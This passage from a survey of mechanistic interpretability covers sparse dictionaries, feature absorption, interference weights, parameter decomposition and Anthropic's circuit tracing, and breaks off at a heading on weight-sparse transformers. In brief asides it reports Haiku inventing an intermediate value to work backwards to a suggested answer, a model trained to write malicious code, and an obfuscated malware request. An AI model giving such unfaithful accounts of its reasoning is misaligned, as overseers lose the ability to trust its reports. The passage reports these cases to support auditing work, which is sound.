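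In 2023, two groups showed that sparse sums of this kind could account for much of the variation in a language model's activations, using directions that people could interpret (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*). Researchers named each direction only after finding it, by looking at the texts on which it was active. The dictionaries then grew quickly because a language model learns so many concepts that only a very large dictionary could hold them all, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. Other researchers found that dictionaries pick up members of a family, such as chemical elements or cities, roughly according to how often text mentions them. This fits Olah's expectation that the rarest features would be the last to appear on any list.

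### The error that remains

Gao and colleagues found that as dictionaries grow, the error is best described by a curve that levels off above zero. This suggests that the ambitious programme can't eliminate the error just by using more computing power to train larger dictionaries. In a made-up example, suppose the error is 10 per cent plus another 20 per cent that halves whenever the dictionary grows tenfold. A dictionary a thousand times larger would reduce the error from 30 to 12.5 per cent, and no dictionary would bring it below 10.

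A small error in the activations can also make a model much worse. When researchers replaced the activations of one layer of GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million directions, the model predicted text only about as well as it had a tenth of the way through its training.

Engels and colleagues studied what the reconstructions leave out, which they call dark matter, in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with two to nine billion parameters. A simple linear formula applied to the original activation accounted for between 70 and 95 per cent of the variation in the size of this error across most of the autoencoders they tested, though they had expected the error to be hard to predict. Linear formulas also predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the error vector. Larger dictionaries had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

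They used this to divide the error into a part that a linear formula could predict and a part that it couldn't. In the middle layers, the predictable part shrank as the dictionary grew by several orders of magnitude, but the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant as long as the number of directions in use per token didn't change. A new autoencoder trained on the unpredictable part alone had worse reconstructions and less interpretable directions than one trained on the predictable part. This suggests that the unpredictable part contains fewer ordinary features that the dictionary has yet to include. It also raised the model's loss in proportion to its size, so it isn't harmless noise.

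Nobody knows what the unexplained part of the activations is. Gao and colleagues speculated that activations might contain something denser than sparse features. Some of it could be curved structure, since researchers have found features in language models that lie on a circle. Engels and colleagues could reduce the unpredictable part by using what autoencoders had found in earlier layers, so at least some of it has structure that a better method might capture. Allowing more directions per token also reduced it, but made the descriptions longer. The result is evidence against the idea that a big enough sparse autoencoder will list everything in a model, but only weak evidence against the idea that such a list exists.

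### Features that split and absorb each other

The directions in a dictionary may also be the wrong ones. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one general direction with several narrower ones. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, measured this in transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input. They trained dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 directions on the same small language model. In the smaller dictionary, 57 per cent of the directions in use had more than one close match in the larger one. If the model has a fixed set of features, at least one of the dictionaries divides them wrongly.

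Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model has one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion", each with its own direction. Whenever the "lion" feature is active, so is the general one, and an accurate dictionary would use both directions. But training can lower the loss by replacing the "lion" direction with the sum of the two and leaving the general direction at zero for that word:

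| Dictionary | Directions in use for "lion" | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | "starts with L" and "lion" | 0 |
| With absorption | "lion" (now the sum of both) | 0 |

The direction that seemed to mean "starts with L" now means "starts with L, unless the word is lion". Someone who checked it on a few dozen words would probably miss the exception. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) proves that for pairs of features like these, absorption lowers the sparsity penalty without making the reconstruction worse, so training on more data would not prevent it.

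The first letters of words make a convenient test because the right answer is never in doubt. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes how researchers first find the direction in the model's own activations that best indicates a letter. They then pick the dictionary directions that detect the letter best and count the words on which these fail. To measure splitting, they check whether adding another dictionary direction clearly improves detection.

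Absorption is a serious problem for Olah's plan to go through a list of features and check what each one does. A deception feature could have unlabelled exceptions and still pass as fully understood, and those exceptions might be the cases that matter.

The penalty also rests on the assumption that features are rarely active. But many of the directions that autoencoders learn are active on a large share of tokens, and researchers worried that these were artifacts of training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) argues that they are real features. If so, models regularly use some features that the penalty discourages autoencoders from learning.

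### Why good features would not be enough

Someone who solved all these problems and found a perfect list of features would still have to work out how the features affect one another. One feature writes a direction into the residual stream and another reads a direction from it, and the dot product of the two directions gives the strength of the connection. Researchers call this number a virtual weight, because it isn't stored anywhere in the model.

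Training can't set all these numbers to their ideal values. Suppose 4,096 features each affect the scores of 4,096 possible next tokens through a stream with 256 dimensions. This gives 16.8 million virtual weights, but they all come from two tables that together hold only 2.1 million numbers, so training can't set one connection without disturbing others. In the example with three arrows, A and B have a dot product of −0.5 even if the network has no use for a link between them. Such accidental connections are called interference weights.

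In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic looked for these weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on English text and code. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features, then wrote out every connection between tokens, positions, features and output scores. This gave about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters. Apart from the transcoder's error, the expanded model behaves exactly like the original.

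They judged each connection in two ways. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. Its helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove it, so a harmful connection has negative helpfulness. For a connection that changes the score of one token by s when that token has probability p, the effectiveness is roughly the average of

½ × s² × p(1 − p)

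A strong connection can therefore have almost no effect. If it adds 3 to the score of a token with a one-in-a-million chance, the formula gives 0.0000045. For a connection that adds only 1 to the score of a token with a 20 per cent chance, it gives 0.08, about 18,000 times as much.

For example, when the model has read "ACETYLCHOL" and then "IN", it correctly predicts "E". Yet the strongest direct connection from "IN" to any output is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever that connection has an effect, it makes the prediction worse. Other parts of the model reliably outweigh it, and it is about a thousandth as effective as the best connections from "IN". When the researchers ranked the connections by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, and the other top connections also led to sensible endings in capital letters.

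This example doesn't depend on whether the transcoder found the right features, because it involves only tokens. Someone reading the model's strongest weights would have taken "utions" for something the model had learned. But strong weights are sometimes informative. A feature for Chinese text connected most strongly to Chinese punctuation and to the first bytes of Chinese characters, and these connections did help.

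In a sample of 1,111 connections, the most effective ones were almost all helpful. In each group, the most effective helpful connection was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Below that level, helpful and harmful connections were mixed, so effectiveness alone wasn't enough to tell them apart.

Turner and colleagues hoped that removing the interference would leave a sparse model that people could read. They removed connections starting with the least effective. The loss was about 3.3 at the start, and it rose by only about 0.01 when they removed 70 per cent of the connections and by 0.07 when they removed 85 per cent. But the remaining 15 per cent were still about 50 million connections, roughly 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. When they kept only 1 per cent, which is roughly the size of the original, the model performed much worse.

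A better way of choosing connections might not help much. In another random sample, nearly half of all connections were helpful on average, though most only slightly. The researchers estimate that the most helpful 2.4 per cent of connections provide 90 per cent of the total benefit, while it takes 13.6 per cent to provide 99 per cent:

| Share of the total benefit kept | Connections needed |
|---|---|
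| 90% | about 8 million |
| 99% | about 45 million |

The smaller set might be a good account of the model for most purposes. But both measures are averages over ordinary text, so the researchers would discard a connection that matters only after a very rare phrase.

Turner and colleagues blame the choice of units more than interference itself. If tokens were described by language and part of speech, for instance, a single rule about which kinds of word follow each other might replace thousands of connections. Their measures could at least help researchers recognise better units, since good ones would let them remove the great majority of connections with little loss in performance. Nobody has found such units even for this model, which is far smaller than GPT-1.

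### Splitting the weights instead

One response is to look for parts in the weights, which carry out the computation, instead of in the activations. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a transcoder has a different architecture from the MLP it replaces, with a much wider layer and often a different nonlinear function, so it can reproduce the MLP's outputs in ways the MLP couldn't. Unless researchers already know how the model computes its outputs, they may choose a replacement that learns a different computation. Parameter decomposition avoids this by splitting up the original weights, so every combination of the parts is still a possible set of weights for the same network.

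The usual building block is a matrix made from two vectors, one of which (v) reads from the input while the other (u) writes to the output. A weight matrix W becomes a sum of these:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + leftover

There are endless ways to split a network into parts. For example, a matrix that copies two numbers unchanged can be split into a part that copies the first number and a part that copies the second, or into a part that handles their sum and a part that handles their difference. Both splits are exact. But if only one of the numbers is nonzero at a time, the first split needs just one part for any given input, while the second needs both. Parameter decomposition looks for a split in which each input needs as few parts as possible.

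The first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition, had three aims. The components should add up to the original weights, the network should need few of them on any one input, and each should be simple, involving as few matrices and as few independent directions as possible. It worked on toy models but needed a great deal of computation and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced both problems. It uses a second network to estimate how far each component can be ablated on a given input, and tests the estimates with random ablations.

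In toy models, researchers know the right answer in advance. For example, a network that stores five features in two dimensions should break down into five components, even though its weight matrix has only two independent directions. The two methods recovered the known mechanisms in several kinds of toy model, including those with superposition, mechanisms spread over several neurons or layers, or mechanisms that needed more than one dimension. The newer method was more accurate. Other researchers used it to find induction heads in a transformer trained on an artificial copying task. These are good results, but the toy models had separable mechanisms because researchers designed the tasks that way.

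In 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues applied a stricter version to a whole language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. For each token, the second network gives every component an importance g between 0 and 1. The researchers then multiply the component by a number m, which can be anything from g to 1, and see whether the model's output changes. An essential component has to stay at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can be fully on, fully off or anywhere in between. Training reduces the sum of five terms, each with its own weighting:

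loss = output error with random m + output error with the most damaging m + components needed + extra penalty for components needed often + size of the leftover

The requirement that *any* combination of unneeded components can be on or off rules out some cheats, such as a lookup table with a separate component for each piece of training text. Such a table would fail the test because switching on the components for other texts would ruin the output. The extra penalty addresses a different problem seen in some earlier runs, where a single component seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input pointed along its reading direction or the opposite way.

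The model's 24 weight matrices broke down into roughly 10,000 components, not counting those that were never needed. On average, 205 were needed at each token. Many had a recognisable role. One in the attention layers responded to "and", "or" and "but", and another to forms of the verb "to be". Two components together made several attention heads attend to recent tokens, and ablating one of them greatly reduced this attention in all of those heads. If a behaviour can be spread over heads in this way, researchers who describe circuits in terms of whole heads may have been using the wrong unit.

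The researchers also edited the model by hand. They chose a component that was active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and changed its output so that the model predicted surprised faces instead. The edit worked, but they had picked an easy case, and fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects.

The decomposition is far from a complete account, however. The original model has a loss of 2.71. With only the needed components switched on, the loss is 2.94, which the original had already reached about 12 per cent of the way through its training. The strictest test went worse. An automatic search for damaging combinations of supposedly unneeded components changed the output moderately after 20 steps and beyond recognition after 320:

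| Steps of search | Difference from the original output (KL divergence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8 |
| 80 | 3.8 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

So some components that the method marks as unneeded do matter in combination. Bushnaq and colleagues think they can improve on this, but they doubt that a decomposition should pass the test perfectly. A determined search can always add up many small bits of interference from otherwise idle circuits, which a short explanation would have to ignore. They are unsure how much robustness is enough, but would settle for a decomposition that holds up under the ablations researchers are likely to perform. That standard is sensible for most work but falls short of full understanding.

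### Larger models and looser tests

Two later methods have scaled to larger models, partly by dropping some of these requirements. In the table, "whole model" excludes the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back.

| Method | Largest whole model | Largest model from which it split one matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Bushnaq and colleagues' 2026 method | Four layers, 67 million parameters | |
| Activation-supported decomposition | GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | Qwen-3-8B |
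| Sparse weight decomposition | GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | Qwen3.5-27B |

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) develops activation-supported decomposition, which ties each weight component to a feature in the activations, so that the component is active exactly when the feature is. Training requires the active components to reproduce the output of the matrix they came from, rather than the output of the whole model.

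To check whether components were interpretable, they showed a language model four texts on which a component was active and one on which a different component was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. For one matrix from Gemma-2-2B, the language model was right 62 per cent of the time with their components and 20 per cent with those from the method of Bushnaq and colleagues. For Qwen-3-8B, the figures were 57 and 22 per cent. This comparison was run by a team with a rival method, and the older method might do better with other settings. But in a separate comparison by Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, the older method also couldn't match the accuracy of other methods on a single matrix of GPT-2 small.

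The older method requires that components add up to the original weights and that unneeded ones can be ablated in any combination. Cao and colleagues dropped both requirements because including them had mixed or negative effects. Their components are easier to interpret, but less is known about whether the model uses them. Tying components to activation features also brings back the assumption of sparse features, which parameter decomposition was meant to avoid. However, removing selected components from Qwen-3-8B changed the intended feature nearly seven times as specifically as removing random ones did.

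Sparse weight decomposition, the method of Yan and colleagues, takes a simpler approach. It approximates a weight matrix as the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A, together with the matching row of B, forms a unit that reads from a few input coordinates and writes to a few output coordinates. The method limits the total number of nonzero entries and, within that limit, makes AB behave as much like W as possible on a sample of real activations. Sparsity here means few connections, whereas in the other methods it means few parts are active at once. The method doesn't train a second network to learn which units matter, so it needed less than 1 per cent of the data that competing methods used. It also gave circuits with fewer connections than a transcoder of equal accuracy did on each of four standard tasks in GPT-2 small.

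Replacing the whole of GPT-2 small was harder, because small errors build up from layer to layer. With about 68 per cent fewer nonzero weights, the model's loss was 3.90. Yan and colleagues then adjusted the remaining weights to predict text better, and the loss fell to 3.44, about the same as that of an equally sparse model trained from scratch. But because this adjustment was aimed at better predictions rather than resemblance to the original model, the result may be a useful sparse model but not an explanation of GPT-2. Yan and colleagues also found that units feeding into an MLP's nonlinear function often interact there, and they warn against treating every unit as independent.

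### Found or imposed

If a network has a fixed set of parts, a good method should find the same ones each time. Bushnaq and colleagues ran each of several methods from different random starting points and measured how closely each part resembled its best match in another run. A score of 1 means the parts are identical.

| Parts compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Transcoder features, trained to match each layer's activations | 0.81 |
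| Transcoder features, trained to match the model's final output | 0.44 |
| Weight components, reading direction only | 0.52 |
| Weight components, writing direction only | 0.48 |
| Weight components, whole | 0.28 |
| Weight components, whole, before any training | 0.01 |

The score for whole components is low partly because it multiplies the similarities of the two directions, so both have to match. But the runs clearly didn't settle on one set of parts. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may be no single correct set, and that many different decompositions could be equally faithful. This would resemble the tiny XOR network, for which researchers found thousands of explanations that passed every test.

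Agreement between runs isn't proof either, because two runs of one method share its assumptions. The transcoders whose runs were most similar also split their features as the dictionary grew. Transcoder features increased almost in proportion to the number allowed, but the weight method used between 6,500 and 7,000 components every time, even when the researchers allowed between half and four times as many. One would expect a stable count if the network, and not the size of the dictionary, determined the number of parts.

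Real parts should also keep working when conditions change. Bushnaq and colleagues trained some transcoders to match the model's final output using undisturbed activations. The best of these raised the loss by only 0.18, but when each transcoder received activations containing the errors of earlier ones, the loss rose by about 3. The transcoders had learned to work together under one set of conditions instead of copying what each MLP does. The weight components raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under every condition. That is worse than the transcoders' best result, but the consistency is better evidence that the components are real parts of the network.

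Sparse weight decomposition finds small circuits because it imposes sparsity, and the model itself may not be organised that way. Yan and colleagues compared the method with two exact ways of factorising the same matrix without sparse factors, and both gave circuits with more connections. One could test whether the units reflect the model's own organisation by rotating the residual stream without changing the model's behaviour. If the method then found quite different units, they would depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

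A method should also be able to show that a network has no simple parts. Tests on toy models with known mechanisms show that parameter decomposition can recover parts that exist, but they don't show what it does when there are none. Researchers could test this by applying it to a network after scrambling some of its weights, the kind of check that discredited some saliency maps. If the components still looked as meaningful as before, their apparent meaning would have come from the method or the input text, not from anything the network had learned.

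## How much has been explained inside large language models

Researchers haven't agreed on the right parts to divide even a tiny language model into, but they have studied larger ones anyway. They first analysed whole attention heads and later features, and have mostly tried to explain one behaviour at a time.

### A circuit for one kind of sentence

Given the text "Mary and John went to the shop, and John handed a drink to", GPT-2 small assigns a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John" as the next word. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behavior to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. These heads form a circuit that works roughly by listing the names, dropping any name that occurs twice and outputting the one that remains. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads find the first "John" and pass on its position. At the end of the sentence,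 inhibition heads use this signal to reduce the name-mover heads' attention to "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

If the model finds the answer by detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues added sentences such as "Mary had a good day", and the share of prompts on which the model rated the wrong name as more likely rose from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. When they added another mention of "John" instead, the share fell to 0.4 per cent. This is good evidence that the model relies on repetition, although the researchers admit that someone could have thought of adding these sentences without knowing the circuit.

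The circuit leaves out the MLP layers, although the model needs them. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little damage, but removing all the layers after the first left the model unable to do the task. The circuit also explains only the choice between two names, because the averages used for ablation preserved the information that a name should come next. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task but counts an answer as right only if the next token is "Mary", and by that measure GPT-2 small gets only about 80 per cent of prompts right.

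The circuit doesn't fully explain even that choice. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared the lead "Mary" had in each. If the circuit contained everything relevant, the two leads should have stayed similar. They did when the researchers removed random heads, but a deliberate search found sets of heads for which the leads differed by up to 3.09 points, nearly as much as the full model's normal lead of 3.56. Other researchers later used sparse autoencoders to revise the explanation, and found that the model tracks whether a name came before or after "and" rather than the name's position.

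### Self-repair

The circuit's three name movers have the largest direct effect on the answer. But when Wang and colleagues ablated all three, the lead of "Mary" fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads began to copy the name instead. Researchers call this self-repair.

Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages it to develop backups. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in models trained without dropout. When they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. Part of the explanation in GPT-2 small is the negative heads, which have less to suppress once the name movers are ablated. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the self-repair in the "Mary" task to two of these heads.

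Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect on ordinary text. They compared how much a head directly adds to the score of the right token with how much the score changes when they ablate the head:

self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score, but removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models, mainly in later layers. It was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

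Some of this repair involves no backup heads at all. Before the output, a LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. A head that agrees with the rest of the model makes the stream longer, so removing that head makes the divisor smaller and everything else larger. Suppose the right token has a score of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head enlarges the rest by 2 per cent:

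(15 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 14.79

The score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other part has changed its behaviour. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect accounts for perhaps 30 per cent of self-repair.

Self-repair is a serious problem for causal evidence because ablation shows what a model does without a part, while researchers want to know what the part does in the intact model. A small effect could mean that the part is unimportant or that another part took over its role. The name movers would look almost irrelevant if researchers judged them only by the effect of ablating them. Researchers can measure direct effects instead, but these miss whatever a part does through later layers.

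### How circuit tracing works

Wang and colleagues needed a separate investigation for one behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic published a more general method, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in detail. It starts by replacing the MLP layers with a transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP. In Anthropic's cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one:

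predicted output of MLP 3 = contributions from features at layers 1, 2 and 3

Cross-layer transcoders produce shorter circuits than ordinary transcoders. When a model completed "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", ordinary transcoders showed a chain of seven steps in which features for Copenhagen activated one another. Cross-layer transcoders reduced the chain to features in the first layer. But if the model actually uses the chain, the shorter circuit is easier to read and less faithful to the model's computation.

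The researchers then choose a prompt and correct the transcoder for it by adding back, as error terms, any differences between its predictions and the real MLP outputs. They also fix the attention patterns and LayerNorm divisors at their values from the original run. The error terms guarantee that the corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right.

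With attention and the divisors fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum:

input to a feature = sum of (activation of an earlier feature × strength of its connection) + error terms and direct effects of the prompt's tokens

In a made-up example, a feature for saying "Austin" receives an input of 3 from a "Texas" feature, 2 from a "capital" feature and 1 from an error term, so half of its input comes from "Texas". The researchers draw all these contributions as an attribution graph, with features as points and contributions as arrows.

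Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so they prune the graph, keeping the points that most influence the output. One measure of what survives is the completeness score, which gives partial credit for each important input that comes from a feature still in the graph. For one prompt about an acronym, the trade-off looked like this:

| Points kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
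| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The researchers group similar features by hand, and finally test the graph by changing those features in the original model.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. In the paper's introductory example, the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the whole answer.

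The graph contained both routes. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for saying a capital to produce "Austin". There were also direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin". The researchers then inhibited groups of features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value, which is a stronger intervention than ablation:

| Features inhibited | Effect |
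|---|---|
| "Dallas" | "Texas" features weakened, and the model named other state capitals |
| "Capital" | Features for saying a capital weakened, while "Texas" features hardly changed |
| "Say a capital" | The model gave answers that weren't capitals |

They also replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is the most persuasive of the tests, because damaging the model was unlikely to produce the right capital for the new state. It shows that the intermediate step exists and affects the answer, but not how much of the original answer depended on that step rather than on the shortcut.

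The method has also revealed steps that are harder to guess, such as planning a rhyme in advance. When Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

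### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and the researchers say that even these examples show only "a small fraction of the mechanisms".

Without the prompt-specific corrections, the transcoder is a much poorer substitute for the model. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs in a small 18-layer model with the transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's in 50 per cent of cases. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, so including easier tokens would presumably have raised the figure. The reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent for this model and 21.7 per cent for Haiku, even though Haiku's transcoder had 30 million features, three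 times as many.

In a graph, whatever the transcoder misses appears as error terms, which affect other features but are themselves unexplained. Sometimes they hide everything of interest. In one prompt, a user asked Haiku to write malware, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Haiku refused, but the researchers couldn't trace why because nearly all the points on the scrambled words were error terms. A safety auditor would particularly want to understand how a model handles such unusual prompts, and the transcoder is likely to do worst on them.

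The graphs also show only active features. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. These are active by default, but the name of a familiar person suppresses them. Explaining why the model answers therefore requires knowing why those features are inactive, and there are tens of millions of inactive features to consider.

The interventions provide only rough support for the rest. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the corrected model and in the original, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged quickly in later layers. They also usually changed whole groups of features at once, at the layer where the change had the greatest effect. These experiments confirm the broad outline of the "Dallas" story, but nobody has checked the thousands of finer predictions that a graph implies.

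Finally, each graph explains one output token on one prompt. To test whether features generalise, the researchers wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during". No feature was active on all 12, so there was no general feature for saying "during", only narrower ones for different contexts. The transcoder also has connections that are the same for every prompt. These could in principle describe the whole model, but the researchers mostly found them hard to understand, partly because of interference weights.

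### Why the model looks where it looks

Holding the attention patterns fixed leaves out much of what a transformer does. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph, which held these patterns fixed, correctly traced "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but didn't show why the model picked that word from the sentence.

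Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of this gap a few months later. A head decides how much attention one token pays to another by combining the activations at the two positions. If one writes each activation as a sum of features, the attention score before the softmax becomes a sum over pairs:

score = sum of (strength of feature i at the reading token × strength of feature j at the earlier token × weight of the pair) + biases and errors

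In the "Sally" example, the important heads responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers stopped these heads from responding to the second property, Haiku named other typical aunts instead. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads responded to features that mark a correct answer, and changing where these features were active changed the letter Haiku chose.

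This is real progress on a gap that had made some graphs useless, but the method creates other difficulties. If 200 features are active at each of two positions, there are 40,000 pairs to consider for a single head. To keep track of the heads, Kamath and colleagues also replaced the transcoder with sparse autoencoders at every layer, so the steps through the MLPs are no longer linear and may apply only to the prompt being studied. And since more attention to one token means less for the others, explaining why a head attends to "Sally" may require explaining why it doesn't attend to the other tokens, which researchers still have to investigate by hand.

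Self-repair seems to affect Haiku too. Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on 3 to 10 per cent of all heads to stop the model from repeating "Sally". When they prevented the other heads from changing their attention in response, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits attention scores into a few readable parts and measures how much of each score those parts leave unexplained. Its abstract still describes the field as lacking tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token.

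### A readable workspace

In July 2026 Anthropic reported a finding that bears on how much needs explaining. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked which words an activation makes a model more likely to say, either immediately or later. For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change in the residual stream would affect the final layer at the same position and all later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to get a table J, and used it to turn any activation into a ranked list of words:

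word scores = softmax(output table × normalised(J × activation))

The averaging removes effects specific to one context and leaves the model's general tendency to say a word. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect, the lists for its middle layers included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Only a few of these word directions are strongly active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues compare them to the global workspace, a theory of the brain in which a small selection of information becomes available to many processes at once. When they suppressed the workspace, the model still wrote fluently and made sense of its input but struggled with more complex reasoning. In models trained to misbehave, the lists contained revealing words, such as "secretly" and "trick" in one disposed to write malicious code.

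If the reasoning that matters most for safety always passed through a small set of readable directions, researchers could learn a great deal without explaining the rest of the model. That would help pragmatists more than the ambitious programme. Most of the model's features lie outside the workspace, and the lists are largely unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. The basic method also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. A list containing "halfway" shows that the model tracked its progress, but not how. A harmful mechanism might not use the workspace, so an empty list couldn't support Olah's claim.

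Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, examined the finding in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). While they wrote, Anthropic was still revising its report, partly in response to their questions. Their review is valuable, but it isn't an independent replication.

### Long answers, chance and tools

Most explanations so far concern a single next word. Current models may write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, and each token requires another pass through the network. When the method works, an experienced researcher usually needs one to two hours to get the overall picture from one of Anthropic's graphs. At that rate, studying one graph for each token of a 10,000-token answer would take five to ten years of full-time work.

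The graphs would also be far larger. About 235 transcoder features are active at each token in Haiku, so ten tokens have 2,350 active features, which form about 2.8 million pairs. Ten thousand tokens would have about 2.8 trillion pairs. Many pairs have no direct connection, and pruning would remove most of the rest, but the number of possible connections still grows with roughly the square of the text's length.

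A model's written reasoning often helps explain its answers, but it doesn't always describe how the model reached them. Lindsey and colleagues found a case where Haiku wrote what looked like a calculation, but had started from a suggested answer and worked backwards, making up an intermediate value that would lead to it.

Random sampling adds to what has to be explained. The software running a language model usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. The chosen token then becomes part of the input, so one unlikely word can change the rest of the answer. If two continuations are plausible at each of 20 points, there are about a million possible answers. Researchers who explain one of them may learn nothing about a rare answer in which the model misbehaves.

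When a model uses tools, part of its next input comes from outside, such as a web page or a program's output. Researchers cannot predict what the page will contain by understanding the model's weights. To claim that the model will never do something, they would need to understand how it would respond to anything a tool might return, including text that someone wrote to manipulate it.

These difficulties are most serious for explanations of single prompts. The weights stay the same throughout a long task, so someone who fully understood them would know every mechanism the model could use, however long it ran. Long tasks are therefore a reason to try to understand the whole model, if that is possible. But as Rule 30 shows, fully understanding a mechanism doesn't always let one predict the result of repeating it many times.

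### What fraction of a model is this?

Nobody has a single percentage for how much of a large model researchers understand. The "Mary" circuit shows why. It is an unusually well-studied behaviour in a small model, and one can still describe its coverage in very different ways:

| What one counts | Share covered by the circuit |
|---|---|
| The normal lead of "Mary" over "John" | 87% |
| Attention heads | 18% |
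| All the model's weights | About 4% |
| Heads, counted separately at each position in the sentence | 1.1% |

The first figure measures success on one task, while the others measure how much of the model the circuit uses. None of them measures how much of GPT-2 small anyone understands. The same heads presumably do other things on other text, so even the 4 per cent figure overstates the share of weights that researchers have fully explained.

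For Haiku, one can't get an overall figure by multiplying the quarter of prompts by the fraction of mechanisms explained in each, because nobody has measured that fraction and the researchers chose the prompts. Calculating the share of features or behaviours explained would require knowing how many there are, and "answers questions about capitals" could be one behaviour or hundreds. Measuring how well an explanation predicts ordinary text gives a definite number, but that number depends mostly on getting common words right.

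*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network more practically, as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. The "Mary" circuit is a small example, since researchers used it to predict that a second "Mary" would confuse the model. But turning this definition into a percentage would require choosing which inputs and goals to include.

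Any reasonable measure of how much has been explained would give a low figure for a commercial model. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, its announcement of the 2025 work, Anthropic wrote that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do". The figure could fall even as knowledge grows. Barez and colleagues warn that the "interpretability gap", the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, may widen as models get larger.

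## What weight-sparse transformers show

Anthropic's circuit tracing replaces parts of an ordinary model with something easier to read, but the replacement loses some of what the model does. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to avoid the need for a replacement by training language models in which almost every weight is zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. Their work is the main test so far of whether changing a model's design makes it easier to understand, and other researchers have since examined it closely.

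### Training with few connections

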